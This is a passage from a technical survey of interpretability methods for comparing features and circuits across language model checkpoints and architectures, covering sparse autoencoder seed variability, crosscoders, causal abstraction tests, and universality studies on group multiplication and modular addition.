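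One study used one-to-one assignment to match features twice, by encoder direction and by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. The threshold is far above chance, since the best of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. Allowing features to reuse partners gave almost the same share, so the matching rule matters much less here than it can for attention heads.

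Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for identifying the passages where it was active. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on letters inside longer words. If the two dictionaries had come from different checkpoints, a researcher might have concluded that the model had lost its feature for legal citations.

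Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders. About 35% of the features in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the others, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features are therefore very reproducible and others hardly at all, so average overlap is a poor guide to whether a particular feature will recur.

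The overlap between feature circuits also depends on how many of their features recur across dictionaries. If a circuit has 20 features at each of two checkpoints and 42% of them match, the circuits share 8.4 features on average, a Jaccard overlap of 0.27, even if the model hasn't changed. Features that matter to a task may be more reproducible than average, but this has to be measured. The ratio that corrects edge overlap for extraction noise also applies here. If dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds share 42% of their features and dictionaries for different checkpoints share 35%, the ratio is 0.83, so most of the mismatch comes from the seeds.

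Some evidence suggests that the 42% overlap reflects poor training and that better autoencoders would agree more. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap rose with training time, and that autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the penalty and smaller dictionaries, found that autoencoders trained from different seeds shared over 90% of their features. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Researchers who want finer features therefore have to accept less agreement or find a training method that avoids the trade-off. The noise level depends on the model, the dictionary and the training method, so a figure from one study can't be applied to another.

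Higher agreement between autoencoders doesn't prove that the model uses the features they learn, because two autoencoders with the same bias can consistently make the same mistake.

### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

One way to avoid matching features between separately trained dictionaries is to start each dictionary from the previous one. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) do this with SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. Only the first checkpoint's dictionary starts from random weights. Each later dictionary starts as a copy of the previous one and continues training on the new checkpoint's activations, which can take less than a twentieth of the usual number of steps. Each feature keeps its number across checkpoints, so researchers can track its direction and what it responds to.

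The method relies on activations changing gradually. Xu and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning rate and bounded gradients, one training step moves an activation by less than a chosen amount ε. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound on movement between neighbouring checkpoints is only 1,000ε.

Starting each checkpoint's dictionary from a copy of the previous one removes most of the variation between seeds, but it also makes features more likely to look continuous across checkpoints, whether or not the model's representations are. If many dictionaries reconstruct a checkpoint about equally well, training will tend to settle on one close to where it started. A feature can then keep its index and roughly its meaning because the previous dictionary had it, even when a dictionary trained from scratch would have divided the activations differently.

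A similar problem may have affected an earlier study that matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team at Google DeepMind that all the dictionaries in that collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

Xu and colleagues distinguish features in Pythia-410m that represent single tokens, such as "century", from those that represent concepts, such as user authentication. Token features exist even before training, presumably because an untrained transformer's activations still contain information about the input token. Finding the same token feature at two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything. Concept features form gradually, and their directions keep changing after their meanings have stabilized.

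The evidence for gradual formation is better protected from the copying problem than the evidence about directions. To measure formation, Xu and colleagues take the 25 contexts that activate a feature most strongly at the end of training. They then calculate how similar the model's activations for those contexts are at each earlier checkpoint, minus the similarity of random contexts:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}_{i}(t) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}_{\text{random}}$$

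This measure uses only the final dictionary to choose the contexts, so copying dictionaries forward can't directly produce the smooth rise. Xu and colleagues also calculate a version from feature activations, which does depend on the earlier dictionaries. But because the contexts are chosen at the end, a feature that the early model had and later lost will never be selected.

The direction measurements do depend on the chain of dictionaries. Copying should make directions look more stable than they are, so the observed movement is more convincing. But continued training could also move a direction when the model hasn't changed. One could measure this by training a copied dictionary for another round on the same checkpoint. Xu and colleagues conclude from a control that the convergence of features isn't an artefact of SAE-Track. It would also be useful to run the chain backwards from the final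 checkpoint and see whether the same features appear at the same times.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids a chain of dictionaries by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining. For each token, the crosscoder receives the activation $x_c$ from every checkpoint *c* and calculates a single list of feature activations:

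$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big) \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

Each checkpoint has its own decoder, so feature *i* has one activation $f_i$ but a separate direction $d_i^c$ in each checkpoint. Training minimises

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i^c\rVert$$

The directions can rotate freely between checkpoints, and the models don't need to have the same width. Because the features are aligned from the start, the question becomes how much each one belongs to each checkpoint. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm,

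$$\mathrm{RelDec}_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{2}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{1}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{2}\rVert}$$

which is near 0 for a feature found only in checkpoint 1, near 1 for a feature found only in checkpoint 2, and near 0.5 for a shared one.

The decoder norms depend on the scale of the activations. If every activation in checkpoint 2 were three times as large, a feature that was equally prominent in both checkpoints would have a relative decoder norm of 0.75 and look specific to checkpoint 2. Rescaling the activations before training the crosscoder prevents this.

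Decoder norms also say nothing about whether the model uses a feature for a given task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measure each feature's indirect effect (IE). They start with a score that is lower when the model does better,

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$$

and define the indirect effect as the increase in *m* when the feature's activation is set to zero. A positive effect means that the feature supports the right answer. To avoid a separate run for every feature, they estimate the effects with integrated gradients. The relative indirect effect has the same form as the relative decoder norm:

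$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{2}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{1}| + |\mathrm{IE}_i^{2}|}$$

With three checkpoints, each gets its own share of the total, so a feature has three values that add up to 1.

### Equal norms and unequal effects

In an invented example, a model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is". A crosscoder finds a feature for plural subjects in both an early and a late checkpoint.

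| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 2 | 2 |
| *m* with the feature | −0.2 | −3.0 |
| *m* without the feature | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Indirect effect | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The relative decoder norm is 0.5, so the feature looks equally shared between the two checkpoints. The relative indirect effect is 1.8/1.9, or 0.95, so nearly all of the feature's effect on the task is in the late checkpoint. Both results are correct because the early checkpoint already represents that the subject is plural but hardly uses this to predict the verb.

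*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. It represents a feature as a vector *d* and whatever reads the feature as a vector *w*, and measures the reading as $w^\top d$. If *w* has length 1, *d* has length 2 and their cosine similarity is 0.05, the reading is 0.1. If *w* then turns towards *d* until the similarity is 0.9, the reading rises to 1.8, so the feature's effect grows eighteenfold even though the feature hasn't changed. The paper is mainly about the opposite case, in which a network trained on a new task keeps an old feature but no longer reads it correctly.

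The relative indirect effect can mislead as well. A feature that raises the right answer's advantage by 0.4 at one checkpoint and lowers it by 0.4 at another has a relative indirect effect of 0.5, because the formula ignores signs. The measure also tends to favour the checkpoint that does the task better. Suppose a feature supplies a tenth of the total effect at both checkpoints, and the total grows from 0.5 to 4. The feature's effects are 0.05 and 0.4, so its relative indirect effect is 0.89, even though its share of the total is constant. Dividing each effect by its checkpoint's total before applying the formula would give 0.5. Both numbers are useful, but only the first would make the feature look specific to the late checkpoint.

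### Features for subject–verb agreement

Bayazit and colleagues studied three models with about a billion parameters each:

| Model | Checkpoints, by tokens of training | Source of agreement examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | BLiMP |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | BLiMP |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | MultiBLiMP and CLAMS |

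BLiMP is in English, and the other two sets cover several languages. The researchers chose checkpoints around changes in accuracy or in the similarity of activations. They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer, using 400 million tokens and comparing two or three checkpoints at a time.

Pythia's accuracy rises from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. The important features at 1 billion tokens include several for particular words, such as "woman", and for word endings. By 4 billion tokens there is a feature for plural nouns that refer to people. Its share of the indirect effect is 0.02 at 1 billion tokens, 0.68 at 4 billion and 0.30 at 286 billion. A feature for prepositions has a share of 0.99 at the final checkpoint. Many important features belong mainly to either the 4-billion-token or the final checkpoint, although accuracy is similar at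 both. The annotators described the features without seeing these shares, so they are less likely to have read the trend into their descriptions.

BLOOM gives a clearer example of features changing while performance stays about the same. Bayazit and colleagues took the ten most important features for each language and counted how many each pair of languages had in common. The overlap is much higher after 341 billion training tokens than after 55 billion, especially among languages written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi shares fewer features with the others, and most of the features it does share are for punctuation or brackets.

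To test the relative indirect effect, Bayazit and colleagues removed important features one at a time and compared how much this changed the score at each checkpoint. The rank correlation between these measured ratios and the relative indirect effect averaged 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo, versus 0.787 and 0.843 for the relative decoder norm. The decoder norm had the higher correlation in one comparison, between OLMo at 4 and 33 billion tokens (0.941 versus 0.915).

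The relative indirect effect had an advantage in this test because it estimates what happens when a feature is removed. The high correlation shows that the gradient estimate works well, but it is weaker evidence that the features are the right units, since the test removes the crosscoder's own features in both cases.

The crosscoder also misses some of the information in the model's activations. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the reconstructions from a three-checkpoint crosscoder, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. They point out that a less trained model already has a high loss, which leaves less room for it to rise. But the missing information could include features that matter to the task, and more of it could be missing from the final checkpoint. These increases are averages over crosscoders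 trained from three seeds. Even if those crosscoders reconstruct the activations equally well, they may learn different features, as the autoencoders for Pythia-160m show.

### False matches and false differences

A crosscoder can make distinct features look like one because it has only one activation per feature and token. Suppose the early checkpoint has a feature for the word "men" and the late one has a feature for all irregular plurals. In text where "men" is by far the most common irregular plural, the two are usually active together. The crosscoder can save space by learning a single feature with one decoder direction per checkpoint, and the relative decoder norm will be close to 0.5. The feature then looks shared, which hides the change from a word to a grammatical category that the comparison is meant to detect. One could check for this by computing the feature's activation separately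 from each checkpoint's part of the encoder and comparing the passages that activate it.

The penalty can cause the opposite error. Suppose that a feature, when active, has a true strength of $a_c$ in checkpoint *c*, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $s_c = f_i\lVert d_i^c\rVert$. For this feature alone, the loss at each checkpoint is $(a_c - s_c)^2 + \lambda s_c$, which is smallest at

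$$s_c = \max\left(a_c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

With λ = 2, the crosscoder shrinks true strengths of 2 at the early checkpoint and 1 at the late one to 1 and 0. The relative decoder norm is then 0 instead of 0.33, so a feature that weakened during training looks as if it vanished.

The penalty also doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting a shared feature in two. The penalty on one shared feature is $f_i(\lVert d_i^1\rVert + \lVert d_i^2\rVert)$. Two features with the same activation, one for each checkpoint, have penalties of $f_i\lVert d_i^1\rVert$ and $f_i\lVert d_i^2\rVert$, which add up to the same total. The only advantage of sharing is that it uses one dictionary entry instead of two. If the crosscoder splits the feature, one copy seems to disappear during training while another seems to emerge. Searching for pairs of checkpoint-specific features with highly correlated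 activations would find such cases.

A limit on the number of active features helps with both problems. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens so that *k* features are active per token on average. It doesn't shrink the weak features it keeps, and two copies of a feature count twice toward the limit. Minder and colleagues (2025) worked on these sparsity artefacts when comparing base models with their chat-tuned versions, and later crosscoder work has followed them in using BatchTopK. But the limit also strengthens the incentive to merge distinct features that are active together.

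### Models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied crosscoders to models with different architectures and tokenizers. They mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, but also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. They wanted to find features that only one model has, but a standard crosscoder favours features that help reconstruct both.

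Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary before training. With 131,072 features and 5% reserved for each model, 6,554 features can read from and write to only Llama, another 6,554 only Qwen, and the remaining 117,964 both. If $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the reserved sets and $I_S$ is the shared set, the loss is

$$\Big\lVert x_A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x_B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B\Big\rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

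where $L_{\text{aux}}$ revives features that have stopped activating. A feature in $I_A$ gets no training signal from model B, so nothing pushes it to become shared.

Training requires pairs of activations for the same piece of text, but one model may encode "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment procedure compares the decoded text and extends whichever side is shorter until the two match. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each side, because only those can depend on the whole piece. The procedure aligned 992 of 1,000 test texts for Llama and Qwen and 991 for the other pair. Most failures were chat texts with special characters. The crosscoders trained on 100 million pairs from the models' middle layers. Two sizes of Pythia would be easier to compare, since they have the same tokenizer and differ mainly in width and depth.

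Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the shared features by using them to translate a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations, from Llama to Qwen. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic and found the ten shared features closest to it. The weighted average of those features' directions in Qwen made Qwen sycophantic too. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction, so the crosscoder hadn't learned that direction as a feature. This is good evidence that the shared features correspond as a group, but a blend of ten features could work even if a few of them were mismatched.

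The test for exclusive features used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 5% of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The dedicated-feature crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, but it usually produced more false positives too. Every type of crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, which supports the view that the standard objective favours shared features.

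In real models, no one knows beforehand which features are exclusive to one model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken tested exclusivity using a separate linear map between the two models' activations. They translated a feature's direction with this map, steered one model with the original and the other with the translation, and had Claude rate how similar the behaviour was from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. Most features in the reserved sets got the maximum score of 5. In a standard crosscoder, many of the 500 features per model with the most extreme relative decoder norms scored 1, meaning that these supposedly exclusive features did the same thing in both models.

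The linear map learns to minimise average error, so it may translate rare features badly. The score could then make a rare feature look exclusive when both models have it. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that exclusivity concerns how a model represents concepts. A feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party was exclusive to Qwen, and steering with it changed Qwen's answers about Tiananmen Square, but this doesn't mean that Llama lacks the concept.

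The researchers set the number of exclusive features in advance, so it isn't a finding. The same crosscoder trained on two identical models would still have 13,108 places for exclusive features and would probably fill many of them. Training it on such a pair, or on two seeds of one architecture, would show how many convincing "exclusive" features appear without a difference in architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features they found don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method for finding candidates to test.

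Results also varied between crosscoders trained with different seeds. All three found the feature for Communist Party alignment, but only two found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, and two found the more specific features about Chinese politics. A feature that one crosscoder misses may therefore still be in the model. The method can also work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Two checkpoints from one training run are similarly closely related, so it isn't clear that reserving features would help to compare them.

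### From matched features to matched edges

Each crosscoder above covers a single layer of each model. It can show that two checkpoints both represent a plural subject, but not which earlier features produce that representation or which later ones use it. Bayazit and colleagues list extending the work from features to circuits as a future step.

To compare an edge, one needs aligned features at two layers and an intervention between them. Suppose feature *i* in layer 8 represents a plural subject and feature *j* in layer 12 represents that a plural verb should follow. The effect of the edge at checkpoint *c* is

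$$E_{ij}^c = f_j^c - f_j^c(f_i = 0)$$

or how far *j* falls when one removes *i* and lets the layers in between recompute. If *j* falls from 3 to 2.8 at the early checkpoint and from 3 to 0.5 at the late one, the effects are 0.2 and 2.5. Both features are present and equally active at both checkpoints, but the early model must get most of its information about the verb from somewhere else.

Using a crosscoder's own activations for $f_j$ complicates this because its encoder sums contributions from both checkpoints. If half of the input to feature $j$ comes from each checkpoint, completely removing the feature from one may reduce $f_j$ by only half. One should therefore measure the change in that checkpoint's contribution to the encoder, not in the combined activation.

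An edge can also get weaker when neither of its two features changes. Masip and colleagues measure how cleanly a layer represents a feature by its allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(d_i^\top d_i)^2}{\sum_j (d_i^\top d_j)^2}$$

which is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. If another feature of the same length rotates until its cosine similarity with $d_i$ is 0.6, $C_i$ falls to 0.74. Any component that reads along $d_i$ now also picks up the other feature, although the norm and direction of $d_i$ are the same as before.

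Seed variation affects edges more than features, because an edge can be compared only if the features at both ends have matches. If 42% of features match at each layer independently, only about 18% of edges meet this condition. The other 82% can't be compared, so they aren't evidence that the connections between features changed. Some information also passes between layers in the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, so any list of edges between features will omit it.

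## Testing each model against a common algorithm

Researchers can also compare two models by writing down an algorithm and testing whether each model follows it. If both do, the models count as alike. This doesn't require matching any of their parts, so the models can have different numbers of heads. The path-patching ratios for indirect objects did this loosely, by measuring how much of each step came from the expected types of head. Causal abstraction is stricter. Researchers treat the algorithm as a causal model whose variables they can set by hand, and check whether changing a variable has the same effects as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

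### The interchange test

Take the task of deciding whether one two-digit number is larger than another. One algorithm compares the tens digits and stores the result as *T* (greater, equal or less), then compares the units digits and stores the result as *U*. It answers "Yes" if *T* is "greater", or if *T* is "equal" and *U* is "greater". To test whether a network has a variable like *T*, a researcher would do the following:

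1. Propose a location for *T*, such as one direction in the residual stream after layer 10.
2. Run the network on a source prompt, "Is 41 > 48?", and store the activation at that location. In the algorithm, *T* is "equal" for this prompt.
3. Run the network on a base prompt, "Is 37 > 52?", but overwrite the activation at that location with the stored one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The base prompt has a *U* of "greater", because 7 is more than 2, so with *T* set to "equal" the answer becomes "Yes".
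5. Check whether the network also answers "Yes".

The correct answer to both prompts is "No", so the network can't get "Yes" by repeating either one's answer. It has to combine the tens digits of the source with the units digits of the base. If the network instead subtracted the second number from the first and checked the sign, and the chosen location held the difference, the swap would insert −7 and the network would answer "No".

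Both algorithms always give the right answer on ordinary prompts, so equal accuracy on those prompts can't establish that two models work the same way. The swaps create cases where the algorithms give different answers.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give a formal definition, which for variable *k* amounts to

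$$\mathrm{IIA}_k = \frac{1}{|I|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in I} \mathbb{1}\big[A_{k\leftarrow s}(b) = N_{k\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

where *I* is the set of inputs, $A_{k\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer on base *b* when variable *k* takes its value from source *s*, and $N_{k\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer after the corresponding swap. The score is the share of swaps on which the two agree. With many possible inputs, researchers use a random sample of pairs. They often don't know where to look either, so a method called Distributed Alignment Search uses gradient descent to find activation subspaces that behave like the variable.

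A wrong hypothesis can still have a high IIA. In the example, suppose the proposed location for *T* actually holds the final answer. Swapping it makes the network give the source's answer, which differs from the algorithm's prediction only when the source has equal tens digits and the two prompts have different values of *U*. For random two-digit numbers, that happens in 5.5% of pairs, so the location scores 0.945. A location that does nothing scores about 0.51, because half of the swaps shouldn't change the answer. If the researcher uses only sources with equal tens digits, the location holding the final answer also scores about 0.51, which makes the mistake obvious.

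The swaps that Bayat Makou and colleagues made between common and rare words may also have moved a finished answer.

### Comparing numbers in six language models

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), an ACL student research workshop paper, studied this kind of task in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts have the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and each model gets at least 98% right. The researchers corrupted each prompt by swapping the two numbers, which reverses the answer. They then patched activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how far this moved the model towards the clean answer, on a scale where 1 is complete recovery.

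In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 had the largest effects. Bhardia and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first component of each head's output separated "Yes" prompts from "No" prompts. The first two components of the residual stream didn't separate the prompts at the input to layer 24 but did at the input to layer 25. Adding or subtracting a head's main direction shifted the model's preference roughly in proportion to the amount and often reversed its answer. Path patching identified an earlier head, 20.12, that feeds both heads in layer 24. One layer 24 head mainly drives a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other mainly drives one that promotes "No".

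The other three Qwen models also have one or two leading heads in a layer about 60% of the way through, and the answer becomes visible just after that layer. In Llama and Gemma, the answer appears earlier, before the heads with the largest patching scores. It is visible by layer 13 of 32 in Llama and partially visible by layer 18 of 42 in Gemma. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a localised circuit, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads.

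Their patching scores support only part of this. The last column gives the strongest head's share of the total for the ten highest-scoring heads, calculated from the paper's rankings:

| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Its score | Second-highest score | Share of top-ten total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 43% |
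| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 15.4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 42 | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 16% |

Gemma's computation fits the description "distributed", but Llama's strongest head stands out more than Qwen2.5-7B's. The Qwen models are also more clearly consistent in their leading heads than in the connections between those heads. The strongest edge that path patching found has an effect of 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.02 in Qwen3-4B.

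The difference in timing is better evidence, but it is based on only two principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Those directions might mostly reflect the size of the numbers, so a Qwen model could represent the answer before its key layer in a direction that varies less. A linear classifier trained on each layer's activations would be a more sensitive test.

Even a real difference in timing wouldn't show whether the models use different algorithms. Bhardia and colleagues didn't specify a high-level causal model or measure IIA, and their clean and corrupted prompts always have opposite answers. A head that writes the final answer would look much the same as one that writes the comparison of the leading digits, because the leading digits differ, and so determine the answer, in eight out of nine random pairs of four-digit numbers. Two Qwen models could therefore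 pass all the same tests even if one compared digits and the other subtracted. Llama and Qwen could also use the same algorithm at different depths.

We also can't tell from the study whether size explains the difference between families, because the two models from other families are the two largest. They are also the only ones listed as instruction-tuned. Judging by the positions where patching had an effect, Llama's tokenizer seems to split each four-digit number into two tokens, while the other models use four, so Llama may need less computation to assemble the number. Within the Qwen family, the key heads stayed at about the same relative depth when the parameter count increased fourfold. Adding Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and a Qwen model of about 14 billion parameters would make it much easier to separate the effects of family and size.

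### Two accounts of the same small networks

In very small networks, researchers can analyse all the weights and try to work out the complete algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine the elements of a group, which is a set of operations that one can chain together and undo. One of their groups, $S_5$, contains the 120 ways to reorder five items. The network receives two reorderings, *a* and *b*, and must output *ab*, the single reordering that has the same effect as both in sequence.

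They propose that the networks use representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn *a* and *b* into the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output layer computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), which is largest when *c* = *ab*.

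In the network studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One is a single number that marks whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. Removing the part of the hidden layer that encodes ρ(*ab*), the standard representation's matrix for the product *ab*, raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the parts that encode ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) had no effect.

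Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis for seven groups, with four seeds each of an MLP and a transformer, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But the networks learned different sets of representations, even when only the seed differed. They call this weak universality, meaning that the networks follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Strong universality would require every network to learn the same features and circuits.

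*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained the same architecture on $S_5$ and the larger group $S_6$ and came to a different conclusion. According to the paper, a typical neuron tests a simple fact about the answer, such as whether the combined reordering moves item 1 to place 5. The reordering applied first moves item 1 to some intermediate place, and the other must move whatever is in that place to place 5. One input gives the neuron a number for the place where item 1 lands (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). The other gives it the negative of the number for the place whose contents move to place 5. The sum is zero exactly when the two places match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of item and place, identify any reordering of five items. A set of reorderings that share a fact like this is called a coset.

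Over 99.2% of the neurons in 228 trained networks showed this kind of structure to some degree, with activations that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Stander and colleagues then changed the networks in ways for which their account makes definite predictions:

| Change to the $S_5$ networks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% |
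| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last result came from replacing ReLU with the absolute value. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a single neuron outputs zero for some mismatches as well as for matches, and the network needs extra neurons to tell them apart. The absolute value is zero only for an exact match. The replacement lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹², although the networks had never trained with that function. Stander and colleagues say that the matrix algorithm doesn't predict this.

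They also explain why the earlier evidence looked convincing. They prove that, for the kinds of coset circuit they observed, counting the cosets that *ab* and *c* share gives logits that correlate with the traces in step 3. The correlation is therefore real, but it doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices.

For the most basic coset circuit, the accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. Write each reordering as a 5 × 5 permutation matrix *P*, which has a 1 where an item goes to a place and 0 elsewhere. This matrix is the standard representation plus a constant part. Each entry of the product is

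$$[P(a)P(b)]_{ij} = \sum_{k} P(a)_{ik}\,P(b)_{kj}$$

which equals 1 exactly when some intermediate place *k* fits both reorderings. That is the fact the coset neuron tests. The network produces information equivalent to the matrix product, so one can recover ρ(*ab*) from its activations, but it gets there by subtracting and checking for zero.

The two accounts don't always agree, because a group can have more types of subgroup than representations. For example, one subgroup of $S_5$ consists of the symmetries of a pentagon, and circuits for this subgroup concentrate on either of two representations, depending on the training run. Chughtai and colleagues would count circuits that use different representations as different, while Stander and colleagues count them as the same because they use the same subgroup.

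### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks can have nearly the same features for modular addition and combine them differently. In modular addition, sums wrap around like hours on a clock, where 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, and many learned to place the numbers on circles. In the Clock algorithm, which earlier work had found, the network multiplies coordinates to add the two numbers' angles.

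The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies between the centre and 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies between the centre and 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is closest to. This requires absolute values, which ReLU layers can compute easily, but no multiplication.

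The weakness of this method is that opposite points, such as 1 and 7, have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet. The logits for candidate answer *c* reflect this:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both are largest for the right answer, but the Pizza logits shrink as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, and three circles brought it to 91.4%. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

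The algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate from 0, where every token gets constant attention, to 1, where attention works normally. Low rates produced Pizza networks and high rates produced Clock networks. The attention rate at which the results shifted from Pizza to Clock was higher for wider networks. At some attention rates, a narrow network will therefore tend to learn the Clock, while a wide one trained on the same task and data will tend to learn the Pizza. This is direct evidence that size can change the algorithm, at least in one-layer transformers between 32 and 512 dimensions wide.

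Depth also seems to matter. About 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task used circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues don't explain most of the non-circular solutions, and some of the circular networks may mix the two algorithms.

Whether two of these networks count as the same depends on how abstractly one describes what they do:

| Description of the algorithm | Networks that match |
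|---|---|
| Return the sum modulo 59 | All accurate networks |
| Put the numbers on circles, combine them, and read off the sum | Clock and Pizza |
| As above, and combine them by multiplying coordinates | Clock only |
| As above, with particular spacings around the circles | Only Clock networks with those spacings |

The first description has no internal variables, so testing it only measures output accuracy. The last would treat networks that differ only in their seed as different. Chughtai and colleagues' weak universality uses a level of detail between these two, because they treat Clock addition as a special case of their matrix algorithm, with different spacings as different representations. They included MLPs trained on modular addition, and checked for circular embeddings and for terms that depend on *a* + *b*. A Pizza network has both, so some of their networks might have counted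 as a match without doing the algorithm's multiplication step.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

The group networks had two serious candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how many explanations of a network would pass if they tested every possible one. They trained MLPs small enough to search exhaustively on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

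The researchers searched in two ways. First, they started from circuits, keeping every subgraph that computes the function by itself and listing every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 interpretations each. Second, they started from algorithms and looked for neurons whose activations matched the algorithms' variables. They tried only two algorithms in the same network and found 159 ways to map variables to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm.

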